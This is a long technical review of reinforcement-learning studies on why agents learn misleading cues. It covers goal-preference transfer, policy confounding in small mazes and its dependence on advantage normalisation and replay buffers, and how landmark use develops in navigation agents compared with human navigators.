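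The agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still had strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds, which shows the lasting influence of the first goal. When the two goals shared a feature, the result looked like blocking. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross ended up with a stronger preference for red, and valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone. Red already led it to the new goal, so the cross shape added less. The agents' reward usually dipped when the goal changed, but in some of these cases it did not. The same mechanism explains the effect of order. Agents often valued the cross shape much less if it was introduced in the second stage alongside a familiar feature, and Brown and Young saw no strong order effects when the goals shared no features.

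### Predicting preferences from training alone

The strongest evidence for the view comes from a method that Brown and Young call *latent policy gradients*. It predicts an agent's preferences from a list of the goals the agent trained on, without using the agent's network or behaviour. It simulates the training of ten numbers instead of the agent's 4.8 million weights.

1. A list φ of ten zeros and ones describes each object, with one entry for each of the four colours and six shapes.
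2. Ten latent numbers, w, stand for what the agent has learned. The value of an object is v = φ · S w, where S is a table shared by all agents. S encodes how quickly each feature gains value, and how far training on one feature changes the value of another.
3. The modelled chance that the agent reaches a goal that is alone in the maze is Π = 1/(1 + e^(−v)).
4. To simulate a stage of training, the method moves w in 100 small steps in the direction that most increases

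J = Π + τ h(Π), with h(Π) = −Π log Π − (1 − Π) log(1 − Π).

The first term is the chance of success. The second, weighted by τ, favours keeping some randomness and stops v from growing indefinitely, so J is highest at v = 1/τ. A second stage starts from the final w of the first.

5. Finally, the method compares its predicted choices with real ones and adjusts S, τ and the starting value of w to reduce the mismatch. That makes 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents together.

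If a stage of training has no distractor and runs until J stops rising, it changes w by

((1/τ − v) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²) Sᵀφ,

where v is the value of the goal before the stage begins. The change is therefore proportional to the gap between the target value and the value the goal already has. This is the shared error of the critic example again. If a familiar feature has closed half the gap, every feature of the new goal gets half the update.

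Brown and Young's fitted numbers make this concrete. The fitted τ is 0.698, so the target is 1.43. For a w that starts at zero, their formulas give these values:

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The first two rows reproduce the difference between the cross and the diamond. In the third row, red has grown stronger, the diamond has kept nearly all its value, and the cross has gained just over a third of the value it would have gained alone.

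The method correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 87.71% of clear-cut pairs, or 79.03% when Brown and Young excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object. A version that used only the last stage of training scored 77.28% and 71.69%, respectively. The 57 numbers had been fitted using these same agents, so Brown and Young checked for overfitting by also predicting outcomes for agents whose training sequences they had left out of the fitting. They measured the mismatch between predicted and actual outcomes with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for perfect predictions. It rose only from 0.151 to 0.153 for the left-out agents, compared with 0.368 for predicting that all outcomes were equally likely.

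A harder test fitted the method to agents with one stage of training, then used it to predict the preferences of agents with two. The mismatch was 0.185, compared with 0.378 when assuming equal chances. Predicting a preference is much better than explaining it after the fact, but this result covers only one network design, one algorithm and one kind of maze.

### Colour or shape?

An older experiment by Langosco and colleagues seems to contradict the finding that shape counts for more than colour. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding runs in which it had to cross the red line to get there). Both teams trained convolutional networks with PPO, so such networks do not consistently favour either shape or colour.

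Research on image classifiers doesn't settle the question either. Brown and Young cite earlier studies in which convolutional networks favoured shape. But when Scimeca, Oh and colleagues made several cues equally predictive in pictures of simple shapes, every network design they tried relied on colour by far the most (*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, 2021). Hermann and Lampinen's *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found that when shape and colour both predicted the label, shape was harder to decode from some layers of the trained network than from those of an untrained one. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) reports that newer training methods made some image networks less dependent on local shape, while other designs remained strongly dependent on it.

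The best evidence about the yellow gem comes from *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, for which Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents. They first examined the original agent's input. The game shrinks its picture from 512 pixels wide to 64, which leaves only two or three pixels per square in the largest mazes. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared completely in about half and the gem in about 20%. So in many of the test mazes, the agent could not see the line it appeared to reject.

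Poor visibility does not fully explain why agents preferred the yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version with 5 by 5 mazes and clearly visible objects in pure colours, and most agents still chose the yellow gem over a red line. When they made the line green, many agents chose the line instead.

The likely reason is that computers store a picture as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can learn to find a yellow line using the green channel alone. A yellow gem is bright in that channel and a pure red line is not, so the agent goes to the gem and appears to follow colour. A green line is as bright as the gem in that channel, so the same agent can go to the line and appear to follow shape. Agents that learned to use the red channel should do the reverse.

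To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on plain black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference. How strongly an agent preferred one line to the other accounted for 56% of the variation in how often it chose the yellow gem over the red line. They also trained agents on a red line, which shows up in only one colour channel against black, and expected these agents to choose a yellow line over a red gem. About half chose the gem, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they don't know why.

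These agents differed only in their random seeds, which set the initial weights and the training levels. Langosco and colleagues had reported consistent behaviour across seeds, as one would expect if the network's bias alone determined which cue an agent follows. In the simpler mazes, the bias seems to have narrowed the options to a few channels, with the one an agent relied on depending on chance. Some outcomes were very rare. Of 512 agents trained on a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

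Brown and Young's set-up differs from the original yellow-gem test in several ways. Each of their maze squares covers 16 by 16 pixels, so the shapes are much easier to see. Their red, blue and green objects each use a single colour channel, whereas yellow uses two. Their network is simpler than the one Langosco and colleagues used, and it trained for 3 million steps per stage instead of 200 million. The objects also differ, which matters a lot in Brown and Young's own results. Their agent trained on a red diamond went mainly by colour, so an agent might well choose yellow over a thin diagonal line.

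To find out which difference matters, one could train both networks on the same objects, with many seeds each, and change one thing at a time. Changing the size of the objects would test whether visibility matters. A more revealing test would change how the pictures store colour, using a fixed recombination of the three channels to give yellow a channel of its own. This would not change anything that a person would call colour or shape. If agents then chose differently between the gem and the line, their preference would depend on the encoding, and a theory of which features are easy to learn would have to start from channels and pixels. If they chose as before, the difference between the two studies would have to come from the network, the shapes or the length of training.

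## The view that the agent's own habits create misleading cues

Langosco and colleagues built the misleading cue into the mouse's mazes. A third explanation holds that an agent can create such a cue itself, in an environment designed without one. A learning agent produces its own training data, so once it settles on a path that earns reward, the data narrow to that path. Two features that are unrelated across the environment can be perfectly correlated on that path, and the network may start to use one in place of the other.

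Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, illustrate this with an imaginary office robot that fetches coffee or makes copies. The quickest way to the coffee machine is along a corridor, so the robot only enters the printer room when someone wants copies. When the corridor is blocked, the robot goes for coffee through the printer room but comes back with a copy, because it has learned to make copies whenever it is in that room.

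If this explanation is right, it should be possible to change which rule an agent learns by changing which experiences it gathers or keeps, without changing the training environment.

### How location replaces the signal in the Frozen T-Maze

Suau and colleagues tested the idea in a small maze. The agent starts at the left end, where it sees a green or purple signal, and must walk to the goal of the same colour at the right end. The reward is +1 for reaching the correct goal, −1 for the wrong one, and −0.1 for each step. The agent always observes its location but sees the signal only at the start. Its network receives a stack of past observations, so the signal remains available later.

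While the agent still wanders, it can be anywhere in the maze after either signal, so it must remember the signal to choose a goal. Then it settles on a route for each signal, such as along the top after green and the bottom after purple. From the first move onwards, being at the top then always means that the signal was green. If the two routes don't overlap, a policy that uses only location earns as much reward as one that remembers the signal.

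To distinguish the two policies, the experimenters added a patch of ice in the middle of the maze that made the agent slide from top to bottom or from bottom to top. An agent that remembered the signal could walk back across. The agents trained with PPO often failed to choose the correct goal after sliding. The ice was new to them, but they could already have crossed from top to bottom in the original maze. This is therefore an out-of-trajectory test, which forces the agent off its usual path within the environment it was trained in.

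The experimenters also checked what the network was using at several points in training. They gave it the same stack of observations with the signal switched from green to purple, and measured how much its action probabilities changed. After 10,000 steps, the signal mattered a lot in the top right of the maze, close to the goals. It mattered less there by 30,000 steps, and only at the start of the maze by 100,000. The agents had learned to use the memory and then stopped using it, whereas the agents that Brown and Young studied kept preferences from their first goal.

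Equal reward explains how the agent could ignore the signal without losing reward, but not why it did. Suau and colleagues suggest that the network forgets, because updates from many near-identical runs replace what it learned from more varied ones. Ease of learning may also contribute, since the agent's current location is probably easier to use than a colour it saw several steps ago. This explanation therefore seems to depend partly on the previous one. The forgetting account also depends on function approximation, in which one set of weights serves many situations. An agent with a separate table entry for each situation would keep its entries for paths it had stopped taking.

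### What policy confounding means

When we observe a trained agent reach the green goal in the ordinary maze, the reward is always +1, because the agent only goes there after a green signal. If we instead place the agent at the green goal, whatever signal it saw, the reward can be +1 or −1. The *do-operator*, a notation from the study of cause and effect, distinguishes observing that a variable has some value from setting it to that value.

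Let s be the agent's full situation, including its history, and let Φ(s) be the part of it that the agent's representation keeps, such as its location. Suau and colleagues say that a policy confounds the representation if, for some situation s and action a,

R(Φ(s), a) ≠ R(do(Φ(s)), a)

or

P(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a) ≠ P(Φ(s′) | do(Φ(s)), a).

Here R is the reward, and P is the probability of the agent's next situation, as described by Φ. The left-hand sides cover only situations that the policy visits, while the right-hand sides cover every possible situation that looks the same under Φ. Policy confounding is therefore a false correlation that the agent's own consistent behaviour creates, and it disappears once we include the situations that the agent avoids.

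Suau and colleagues prove that if a representation omits information the task requires in general, but still predicts rewards and next situations perfectly along the paths the policy takes, then the policy has confounded the representation. The proof shows that such representations can exist, but experiments are needed to determine whether a network learns one.

### Keeping old experience and adding randomness

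Suau and colleagues ran experiments in the Frozen T-Maze and two other small mazes, with 10 random seeds for each result. In Key2Door, the agent starts at the left end of a corridor, picks up a key nearby and walks to a door at the far end. It observes only its location, so it has to use its past locations to work out whether it holds the key. In training, it always has the key by the time it is near the door. In the test, it starts without the key, next to the last cell.

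Diversion shows that the problem doesn't require memory. The agent observes its column and row, which is all it needs. But the best path in training stays in the top row, so the agent can learn to ignore the row. This stops working in the test, when a diversion sign forces the agent into the bottom row.

In all three mazes, the PPO agents' return in the test version first rose with their training return, then fell as they committed to a path, while their training return stayed high. Agents trained with DQN, which is Q-learning with a deep network, performed optimally in both the training and test versions long after they had settled on the best path. Their replay buffer held 100,000 experiences from a mix of old and new policies.

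PPO and DQN differ in many ways, so a better comparison is between two DQN agents that differ only in how much experience they keep. When the replay buffer held only the last 10,000 experiences, DQN's test performance in the T-Maze also got worse after the early exploration. The smaller buffer had filled with runs from recent, very similar policies. Buffer size affected test performance in the other two mazes too.

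The original T-Maze already contained situations that would have separated the cue from the goal. The agent visited them early in training and then stopped, and a larger buffer made a difference because it kept the record of those visits. A defender of the first explanation could correctly reply that the data still failed to separate the cue from the goal, but adding more levels of the same kind would not obviously have had the same effect as the larger buffer.

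Random actions can also keep the data varied. DQN's exploration rate, the share of actions it picks at random, normally fell to zero after 20,000 steps. When the rate stayed at 0.1, DQN did well on the T-Maze test even with the small buffer. PPO's test performance stopped deteriorating when random actions replaced 20% of the agent's own. Randomness also helped in Diversion, but not in Key2Door.

### What the advantage function changes

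PPO's failure in these mazes seems to have depended partly on a common implementation detail. PPO is a policy-gradient method, which makes an action more or less likely according to a weight. The weight could be the expected return Q(s, a), but it is usually the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average. Subtracting V(s) makes learning less noisy, and *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) argues that it also protects against policy confounding.

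Suppose the agent's representation can't distinguish between certain situations. V must then be an average over all of them, and Suau shows that the advantage equals

A(s, a) = (1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) × (Q(s, a) − Q̃).

P(s, a | Φ(s)) is the share of visits, among those that look the same under Φ, in which the agent is actually in situation s and takes action a. Q̃ is the average Q of the other situation-action pairs that look the same, weighted by how often they occur. The first factor shrinks as a pair becomes more habitual.

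Suau's worked example uses a slightly different version of Key2Door. The corridor has locations 0 to 6, and the agent starts at location 2 and must go left for the key before going right to the door. At location 6, moving right has a Q-value of 1 with the key and 0 without it. The table shows what happens if the representation keeps only the location and the policy becomes more consistent.

| Chance of choosing the better move | Visits to location 6 with the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
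|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

In the first row, the agent has the key and moves right in 0.832 × 0.5 = 0.416 of its visits, so the factor is 1 − 0.416 = 0.584. The other combinations have an average Q of 0.477, so the weight is 0.584 × (1 − 0.477) = 0.305. By the last row, the habitual move gets almost no weight, while moving right without the key gets a large negative weight. If the weights were Q-values instead, the habitual move would keep a weight of 1 and the mistake would have a weight of 0.

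The table also suggests why random actions didn't help in the earlier Key2Door. The agent there has only two moves to choose from, so if 20% of its actions are replaced at random, it still makes the better move about 90% of the time and almost never gets to location 6 without the key. In Diversion, one random move is enough to put the agent in the bottom row.

The choice of weight would make no difference if each update used an unlimited number of samples. Take an agent at location 6 with the key that moves right 90% of the time, and suppose training adjusts only the log-odds of moving right. Each move right adds 0.1 times its weight, and each move left subtracts 0.9 times its weight. The Q-values are 1 for right and 0.95 for left, so the average change is

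0.9 × 0.1 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.0045.

The advantages are 0.006 and −0.044, which give

0.9 × 0.1 × 0.006 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.044 = 0.0045.

But a small batch may contain only moves to the right. Each move then adds 0.1 with Q-values and just 0.0006 with advantages. Training on Q-values therefore keeps pushing the agent strongly towards "go right at location 6", a rule the network can easily apply whether or not the agent has the key.

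Suau tested this in the same three kinds of maze, again with 10 seeds, using PPO and a simpler policy-gradient method called REINFORCE. Agents trained on advantages did well in both the training and test versions, while those trained on Q-values did poorly in the test versions. When Suau switched the signal in the T-Maze, agents trained on Q-values largely ignored it except at the start, while those trained on advantages responded to it throughout the maze. The agents trained on advantages also kept taking varied routes, so part of their success may have come from more varied data and not directly from the weighting.

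### Why PPO failed in the earlier experiments

PPO failed in *Bad Habits* even though it normally uses advantages. Suau suspected that normalisation was the cause. Most implementations of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size, so they no longer shrink as the policy settles down. In Key2Door, PPO did indeed do badly on the test with normalised advantages and well without normalisation.

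Dividing every advantage in a batch by the same number doesn't change their relative sizes. This suggests the protection comes mainly from habitual updates fading over time, and less from rare samples counting for more within a batch. The experiments don't separate these two effects.

Batch size can't explain the difference between the papers, because both used batches of 32 for PPO. For agents trained on Q-values, though, larger batches improved test performance in Key2Door and Diversion but had little effect in the T-Maze.

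The later version of Key2Door also let the agent observe directly whether it had the key, which the earlier agent had to infer from its past locations. This made the task easier, so the later agent's success doesn't show that using advantages would have let the earlier one succeed. In the other two mazes, the agent observed much the same things in both papers, so a visible key can't explain those results. But the learning rate, the penalty for each step and the length of the T-Maze memory also changed between the papers. Comparing PPO with and without normalisation therefore gives better evidence than comparing the two papers.

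The theorem is also limited by its assumption that the estimate of Q comes at least partly from the rewards that actually followed. If a network with the same blind spot also estimated Q, the formula would not hold in this form.

### Evidence from larger environments

Suau and colleagues designed these tiny mazes to expose the problem, so they don't show how often it occurs in realistic settings. Older work on video games contains some likely cases. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, rewarding them for moving to the right. Maps of which pixels influenced the agent highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could still reach the target training reward of 5,000. Blacking out the scoreboard during training raised the average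 reward on unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between runs was 40.

An agent can infer its position from a timer only if it gets through the level in the same way each time, so this fits policy confounding well. The maps also highlighted clouds and other background objects. These are weaker evidence because the background scrolls as the character advances, whatever the agent's habits. The test used new levels, so it was not purely an out-of-trajectory test.

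If a game always starts and unfolds in the same way, an agent may not need to look at the screen. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes the Brute, an algorithm that exploits this in Atari games. To prevent this, the paper proposes "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The Brute shows that memorised sequences of actions can score well, but it isn't evidence that deep networks learn them.

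*Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023) took agents off their usual paths directly, by making simulated robots take over halfway through the successful runs of other, independently trained agents. With a human-shaped robot, PPO agents failed in 3.9% of cases when they continued from their own runs, but in 81.6% when they took over from another PPO agent. Agents trained with two off-policy methods, SAC and TD3, failed in 38.0% and 60.5% of cases when they took over from another agent trained with the same method. With a four-legged robot, which is harder to tip over, PPO agents failed in only 3.5% of cases.

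Suau and colleagues count this as a simple form of policy confounding. Each agent balanced in its own posture and may have learned actions that worked only from that posture. But the experiment didn't identify a false cue, and an agent may fail in an unfamiliar posture because it has never practised recovering from it. A similar ambiguity affects agents that plan using a learned model of their environment. *Deep SPI* (2025) notes that such a model can become unreliable when a new policy differs greatly from the one that collected the data.

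Green, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, trained drone-racing policies with PPO, each on a single track. They then added an extra gate directly on the path that one policy already flew. The drone did not need to change course, but it lost stability and crashed after clearing the gate. Another policy turned the wrong way at the first gate of a new track, in the direction its training track had required. Each policy seems to have memorised one sequence of observations and actions. The extra gate also changed what the drone observed, so the first test was partly a test on a new layout.

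Experiments that change the agent's data give better evidence about the cause. Lan and colleagues had SAC agents start some training runs from states in their own past, preferring those that now had a low Q-value. With no additional training steps, this reduced the agents' failure rate when taking over from other SAC agents from 38.0% to 5.8%. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) found that beginning each training episode of the Atari game *Amidar* with 50 random actions nearly doubled an agent's reward when it took over from human players. These agents were DQNs with replay buffers, so a buffer alone does not always prevent the problem.

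Varied starts can even help on levels the agent has never seen. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, built a cross-shaped world in which the agent starts at the end of one arm and must reach the centre. Each of the four training versions has its own starting arm and background colour, so the colour predicts the correct move on the best paths, although the agent could reach every arm against every background. Over 100 seeds, PPO agents solved all four versions but did badly with a new background colour. Agents that first explored and then learned to reach the centre from wherever they ended up did much better.

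Weltevrede and colleagues call this method Explore-Go. It also improved performance on new layouts in a grid of four rooms, with both PPO and DQN, and in a first-person 3D labyrinth, with a version of PPO that has memory. In the four rooms, DQN agents that explored more throughout training visited more of the environment than Explore-Go agents, but they estimated values less accurately and did worse on new layouts. Visiting unusual places seems to help most when the agent also learns what to do there.

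In much larger models, the same rise and fall in test performance may have another cause. In *WCM* (2026), a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into robot movements, improved and then declined in out-of-distribution tests during reinforcement learning. Fixing the critic's estimate at zero gave better results in these tests at a similar level of training performance, so the paper suggests that the critic may have overfitted. Suau's account might suggest that this change would do harm, since nothing is then subtracted from the return. However, the tests were not designed to force the model off its usual paths, so they don't show whether its habits had created a misleading cue.

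## Does seeing a landmark often teach an agent to use it?

The mouse in the cheese mazes followed a cue it should have ignored. An agent can also make the opposite mistake, passing a useful landmark thousands of times without learning to use it. Each of the three explanations suggests a possible reason. The agent may lose too little reward by ignoring the landmark, the network may learn other features more easily, or the agent may have settled into a route that doesn't require the landmark.

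Liu and Borisyuk studied this in an arena where a coloured wall sometimes blocks the quickest route. They varied how often the wall was there, and concluded that using a landmark to navigate contributes more to a robust representation of it than seeing it often does. They designed the experiment as a model of how people from different cities find their way.

### Navigators from Padua and Salt Lake City

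The Dual Solutions Paradigm, the maze test behind their experiment, has a forerunner in the rat research described in *Place vs. Response Learning*. Rats in a plus-shaped maze always started from the same arm and found food in the same other arm. The only landmark was a reflective disc just outside the maze. A rat could reach the food either by steering by the disc or by making the same turn each time. To find out which habit a rat had, the experimenters moved the disc to the opposite side of the room. Because all the rats had trained with the disc in place, the test measured whether they used it rather than whether they had seen it.

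Barhorst-Cates, Meneghetti and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of home environment structure on navigation preference and performance*, gave the human version of the task to 56 students in Padua and 56 in Salt Lake City. Participants watched three one-minute videos of a route past 12 objects in a virtual maze. They then had 39 seconds to reach a named object from a random starting place. Their score was the share of successful trials in which they took a shortcut, counting only trials that offered one.

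Salt Lake City's streets form a grid, and mountains are visible from almost anywhere in the city. Padua has winding streets and no view of mountains. The Padua students took more shortcuts than the Utah students, with an average score of 0.57 against 0.45, although the experimenters had expected the opposite. The Padua students also pointed more accurately to places in their own city, with an average error of 16 degrees against 33.

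Another virtual task gives the most direct evidence about exposure. Participants had to return to a remembered spot, using either nearby trees, bushes and rocks or only the sun and distant mountains. The Padua students did better than the Utah students with the nearby objects. With the mountains, the two groups did about equally badly, even though the Utah students had mountains around them every day. Barhorst-Cates and colleagues suspect that the mountain condition was too hard for a difference to show.

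The difference in shortcut-taking is also uncertain. Because of a technical error, all the Utah students were tested in one maze, while most of the Padua students used another. With a more lenient definition of a successful trial, the scores were 0.51 and 0.43, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. It is also unclear whether taking shortcuts helped. In the reported results, people who took more shortcuts found fewer objects, but the paper's discussion describes the opposite relationship.

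A much larger sample comes from players of the video game *Sea Hero Quest*. According to Science News' *Where you grew up may shape your navigational skills*, people from rural areas had an advantage, which was bigger where cities were simpler. The Psychologist reports that people from places with grid-like cities did better on grid-like levels of the game. But players gave only their home country, so the researchers had to use one measure of street layout per country. The data also can't establish that childhood surroundings caused the differences.

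### An arena with a wall that sometimes opens

Liu and Borisyuk represented the contrast between the cities with a single number, p. Their arena is a 300-by-300-unit square. A long wall separates the main area from a corridor along the top edge, and an invisible target lies in the top right corner. The agent starts at a random place below the corridor, facing a random direction. One entrance to the corridor is always open, but it takes the agent the long way round. A second entrance offers a shorter route and is open with probability p in each episode. When it is closed, a pink wall fills the gap, while all the other walls are white.

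The agent has 12 sight lines, each giving the colour and distance of the wall it meets, so an observation is 24 numbers. At each step the agent can turn left or right by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), move forward 10 units, or do nothing. Reaching the target earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. All other steps earn nothing, and an unsuccessful episode ends after 200 steps.

The network has a recurrent layer, which gives the agent a memory by carrying information from one step to the next, and then splits into an actor and a critic. Liu and Borisyuk trained each agent with PPO at one fixed value of p, from 0.1 to 0.8. Training continued for 6 million steps after an agent's average episode length first fell below 180 steps. They counted from that point because the time to the first lucky successes varied a lot. At 36 points along the way, they froze a copy of the network and tested it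 from 50 fixed starting positions, in 50 episodes with the gap open and 50 with it closed.

Taking the shortcut route through the gap is the better solution here. Always taking the long way round is less flexible and wastes time, though it still reaches the target. Both test conditions also occurred in training, so the experiment doesn't show how agents behave out of distribution, and an agent that ignores the open gap is not following a shortcut rule.

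In the comparison with people, agents trained at p = 0.1 represent Salt Lake City, which has few shortcut routes and a landmark that is nearly always visible, and agents trained at p = 0.8 represent Padua. The analogy is loose because the pink wall disappears when the route opens, while a mountain stays visible whichever streets are open.

### What the agents learned to do

All the agents soon mastered the closed episodes, in which there is only one way to the target. In the open episodes, agents trained at p = 0.1 took the open route about half the time by the end of training, while those trained at p = 0.3 or more took it nearly every time. Liu and Borisyuk think that the slower agents might have caught up if trained for longer.

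The first explanation accounts for much of this. For an agent that always goes the long way round, the open episodes work like distinguishing levels, but the agent loses little return in them because it still gets its reward of 1, only later. Suppose, with invented figures, that the open route takes 20 steps, the long way takes 30, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The returns are then 0.82 and 0.74, so the habit lowers the return by 0.08 in each open episode. Averaged over all episodes, the loss is 0.008 at p = 0.1 and 0.063 at p = 0.8.

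This may also be why 10% of episodes did not fully change the agents' behaviour here, while a much smaller share had a large effect in CoinRun, where an agent that missed the coin got no reward.

Agents trained at p = 0.3 took shortcuts almost as often as those trained at p = 0.8, so the relationship between p and shortcut-taking was far from linear. Liu and Borisyuk predict a similar pattern in people. They expect that adding a few guided walks through the middle of the maze to the Dual Solutions Paradigm would lead participants to take many more shortcuts, and that the first few walks would have the largest effect.

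### Location first, landmark later

To see what the networks had learned, Liu and Borisyuk recorded the activity of the 64 nodes in the recurrent layer. They drew a heatmap of each node's average activity across the arena, on a 30-by-30 grid. They then calculated the standard deviation within every 5-by-5 window of the heatmap and averaged the results. A low average means the heatmap is smooth, so the node's activity depends consistently on the agent's location.

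This average fell quickly while the agents were mastering the closed episodes, then levelled off. The agents kept getting better at using the open route, so a stable code for location was not enough for the best behaviour. Heatmaps that picked out the target's corner also became less common, while those that picked out the entrance on the long way round became more common.

Liu and Borisyuk measured each node's landmark sensitivity by comparing its heatmap from the 50 closed episodes with its heatmap from the 50 open ones. A larger difference gives a higher score, and the two heatmaps look clearly different at scores above about 20. In most agents, the average score dipped early in training and then rose. The dip was smallest at p = 0.1, where the pink wall was present in 90% of episodes.

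By the end of training, the order had reversed: agents trained at higher p had higher landmark scores, even though the pink wall was present in only 20% of episodes at p = 0.8. Agents that nearly always took the open route had average scores above 20, whatever their p. This reversal is the main evidence that use matters more than exposure.

However, part of the correlation between the landmark score and use of the open route may come from the way the score works. A skilled agent takes different routes in open and closed episodes, so it reaches the same place with a different heading and recent history. A node that tracks heading or past movements will then produce two different heatmaps, even if the pink wall has no direct effect on it. An agent that always goes the long way round has no such difference in its routes, so the score would tend to rise with use of the open route anyway.

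Opening the gap also changes the distances measured along the sight lines, so a node that detects a gap by distance would count as sensitive to the landmark even if it didn't respond to colour. The early dip is also hard to interpret, because heatmaps are noisiest at the start of training and two noisy heatmaps differ by chance. Comparing two sets of closed episodes would show how much of the score is noise, though noise alone wouldn't obviously explain why the dip was smallest at p = 0.1.

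### Does the network encode a planned route?

Another measure uses all 64 nodes together. Liu and Borisyuk took the moments before an agent entered the corridor and divided them into two groups, according to whether the agent went on to take the open route or the long way round. Each moment is a point in a 64-dimensional space. They paired points u from one group with points v from the other so as to make the total distance as small as possible, and calculated

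W = (1 / (N D)) Σ |u − v|,

where N is the number of pairs and D is the largest distance between any two recorded points. A higher W means that the network's activity differs more between the approaches to the two routes. Unlike the landmark score, W rose steadily throughout training, and agents with a higher W took the open route more often.

W still rose with skill when Liu and Borisyuk used only open episodes. This is evidence against a simpler explanation they considered, which is that a well-trained agent takes the long way round only when the gap is closed, so its two groups of moments increasingly differ in whether there is a pink wall to see. At p = 0.8, W also kept rising after the agents' use of the open route had levelled off at around 90%.

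In their strongest check, they recorded the actions of one agent that took the open route about 60% of the time, then made every agent repeat those actions while they recorded its network's activity. All the networks therefore received the same observations, and W still increased with training. The differences between agents trained at different values of p shrank or disappeared, which suggests that those differences came largely from the agents' behaviour.

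Liu and Borisyuk interpret W as a sign that the network encodes the agent's intended route. The prescribed trajectories show that training changed how the networks respond to the same input, but the agents had not chosen those routes, which makes it harder to attribute the change to intention. An agent on its way to the gap also faces a different direction from one on its way to the far entrance, so a network that had become better at tracking heading and recent movements could produce a higher W without representing any plan. Comparing moments with the same position, heading and recent history would help to rule this out.

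Nodes with high landmark scores contributed more to W than other nodes, even in open episodes, which had no pink wall. These nodes may help the agent choose a route, or they may just be among the more informative nodes in general. Liu and Borisyuk suggest switching these nodes off to see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

### What else changes with p

The case for use over exposure depends on comparing agents trained at different values of p, but p changes several things together.

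| p | Episodes with the pink wall | Episodes with the open route | Success of the best guess about the gap | Final use of the open route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 10% | 90% | about 50% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 30% | 70% | nearly 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | nearly 100% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 80% | 80% | nearly 100% |

Agents trained at higher p saw the landmark in fewer episodes, but they also had more practice with the open route and more to gain from taking it. Any of these three differences could have caused the late rise in landmark scores.

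Liu and Borisyuk also describe the high-p arena as the greater navigational challenge, but that depends on what makes an arena difficult. Uncertainty about whether the gap is open is greatest at p = 0.5, while a high p makes the target easier to find. Untrained agents did tend to reach the target sooner when the shorter route was often open.

Exposure to the pink wall was not enough in this experiment. Agents trained at p = 0.1 had the wall in nine episodes out of ten and still missed the open route about half the time. But the experiment doesn't show that using the wall as a landmark is what strengthened its representation.

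A better design would hold p at 0.5 and hang a curtain across the gap, so that the sight lines return the same colour and distance whether the gap is open or closed. A coloured panel next to the curtain would appear in 20% of episodes for some agents and in 80% for others. For half the agents in each group, a pink panel would mean the gap is closed and a blue panel would mean it is open. For the other half, the two colours would appear equally often but at random. How often agents see the panel would then vary separately from whether its colour is useful, and the gap would be open equally often for every agent.

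If usefulness matters more than exposure, agents that see an informative panel in 20% of episodes should become more sensitive to its colour than agents that see a meaningless one in 80%. Experimenters could measure this sensitivity by feeding every frozen network the same recorded observations, changing only the panel's colour, and comparing the action probabilities. They would also need to count how often the panel was in view, because an agent's actions partly determine what it sees. Lengthening the long way round would then test the effect of making mistakes more serious.

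*Navigation task and action space drive the emergence of egocentric and allocentric spatial representations* (2022) varied what agents needed landmarks for. In one task, a deep reinforcement-learning agent had to use stable landmarks to find a fixed, unmarked goal. In the other, the goal moved often but was marked by a visible cue, so the agent could head for the cue. As the title indicates, the task influenced which kinds of spatial representation emerged.

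### The same poster, used and unused

In an earlier experiment, some agents had a useful landmark in every episode and still did not rely on it. In *Investigating navigation strategies in the Morris Water Maze through deep reinforcement learning*, Liu and Borisyuk (2024) simulated a test in which a mouse swims through cloudy water to find a hidden platform. The simulated arena was square, with an invisible platform near the south-east corner. The agents had the same kind of sight lines as in the later experiment. Each trained with one of seven arrangements of coloured walls or posters.

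When agents could work out where they were from the wall colours alone, nearly all of them learned to go straight to the platform. They also did so with a single poster on the east wall, close to the platform. A poster on the north or west wall was much harder to use. An agent cannot turn and move forward in the same step, so looking around for the poster takes time. Many agents instead learned to circle the arena at a fixed distance from the walls until they ran into the platform. Circling became less common with training, but some agents kept relying on it. They may have had too little to gain from changing. They also kept collecting experience from the same track, like the agents whose habits created misleading cues.

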